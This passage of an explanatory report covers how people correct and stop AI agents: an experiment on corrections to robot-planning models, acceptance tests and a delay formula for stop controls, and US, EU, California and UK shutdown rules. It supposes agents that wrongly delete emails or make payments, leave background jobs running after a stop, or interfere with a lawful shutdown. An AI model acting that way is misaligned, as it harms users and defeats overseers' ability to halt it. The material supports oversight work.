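Success rates rose in 18 of the 71 usable comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. In the sealed-room scenario, the average across the nine models rose from about 42% to 72%. In the scenario where an urgent task appeared partway through, six models improved, but the average fell from about 83% to 78% because two did much worse, including one that dropped from 80% to zero.

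DeepSeek-R1 produced no usable result in a scenario with a narrow corridor. With the corrections added, it reached its limit of 4,096 tokens, the units of text a model generates, before assigning any tasks. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted whether the corrections would help, so Tran and colleagues recommend testing each model before using it this way.

The experiment does not show that the form is better than typing a correction, because the models in the comparison group received no correction. The other group therefore had information that the comparison group lacked, such as the fact that a room was sealed. A fair test would give both groups the same correction, one as ordinary text and the other through the form.

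The evidence about persistence is also indirect. The software supplied the corrections before the first planning step, and the measurements cover completed tasks and how long robots spent moving, stuck or idle. They do not show whether a model still followed a correction after many steps. Researchers could test this directly by giving a correction partway through a long task and recording how often the agent broke it in the next ten steps, the next fifty and so on.

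The design also assumes a single trusted supervisor. If two people gave conflicting corrections of the same kind about the same robot, the later correction would replace the earlier one, even if the earlier one had a better reason behind it.

### Acceptance tests for stopping

A buyer can ask for four measurements before accepting an agent. The invented figures below describe an agent that wrongly deletes two emails a second and has deleted 300 by the time its user decides to stop it.

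| Measurement | Typed stop | Enforced stop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to last action | 40 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Actions completed after the stop | 80 | 3 |
| Jobs still running five minutes later | 1 | 0 |
| Share of changes restored | 342 of 380 (90%) | 273 of 303 (90%) |

The time taken to stop an agent should be measured from when the user decides to stop it, so that it includes any time needed to reach a control on another computer. The measurement should end at the last change in the mailbox itself, because the screen may show "stopped" while a remote job continues. The time the user took to notice the problem should be measured separately, because a faster stop control cannot shorten it.

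In the example, the user can restore 90% of the emails after either stop, but permanently loses 38 with the slower one and 30 with the faster one. A percentage can also hide a serious loss. An agent that made 99 edits and one mistaken payment would score 99% if the user could undo the edits but not the payment. Testers should therefore list the changes that nobody could undo, and count a refund as compensation rather than as undoing the payment.

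The acceptable delay depends on what the agent can do in that time:

longest acceptable delay = largest acceptable further loss / (actions per second × largest loss per action)

If an agent can make one payment of up to £500 every five seconds, and the company can afford another £2,000 in mistaken payments, the agent must stop within 20 seconds. Reducing the limit to £100 per payment would allow 100 seconds. A company that cannot make the agent stop faster can get a similar benefit by restricting what the agent can do.

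Testers should inject faults at difficult moments, such as just after the software has condensed the conversation, while a payment is awaiting confirmation, or when several other agents are doing delegated tasks. They should try stopping the agent from a phone, with the agent's network connection cut, and from the account of a colleague who may have to act when the usual user is away. They should also restart the computer and wait for the next scheduled run to check that the agent does not start again by itself.

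These tests take much less time and effort than driving experiments, because a computer can run hundreds of trials overnight on copies of the data. But automated trials test only the controls. Testing whether users notice an error and know which control to use still requires human participants.

### Law and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires a stop button for high-risk systems, does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An agent that sorts one person's email would usually fall outside both groups. The Article also sets no time limit for the halt, whereas the UN steering rules specify a force of 50 newtons for testing.

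The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require some companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. The U.S. Congress record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. IT Brew mentions a Senate bill announced in September that proposes an "emergency button".

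The House bill would initially apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. The Department of Homeland Security could order such a company to act after a "covered incident", such as interference with a lawful shutdown or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

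The definition of a covered incident also includes an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this might cover an agent that deletes somebody's emails against instructions, if its model is large enough. But the bill requires any order to be proportionate, and it directs the department to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving essential services to a backup.

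Even a complete shutdown under this bill would cover only part of the stop sequence. If the provider switched off the paying agent's model, the agent could make no more decisions, but the hourly program on the rented server would keep running because it does not need the model. The bill does not require the provider to find such programs or help users reverse what the agent did.

California is considering a similar power. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the executive order Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September asked officials and experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, but did not require a kill switch. In 2024 Newsom vetoed the bill SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

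The recommendations, which are now public, would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency, adds that an order would take effect before any court reviewed it, but that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

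The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives advice better suited to organisations running their own agents. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, it tells them to maintain an emergency shutdown capability so they can quickly "pull the plug", and to make each action traceable to a particular system or user. Being able to trace actions would also help them find delegated jobs and decide what to reverse. DIGIT adds that an agent's instructions should make clear when it must stop and seek human approval.

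Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes this advice, published on 20 August 2026, as interim until formal guidance replaces it. In earlier guidance, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC asked organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong. In the payment example, that person would need access to the stop control, the authority to interrupt the company's payments and someone to cover for them when they are away.
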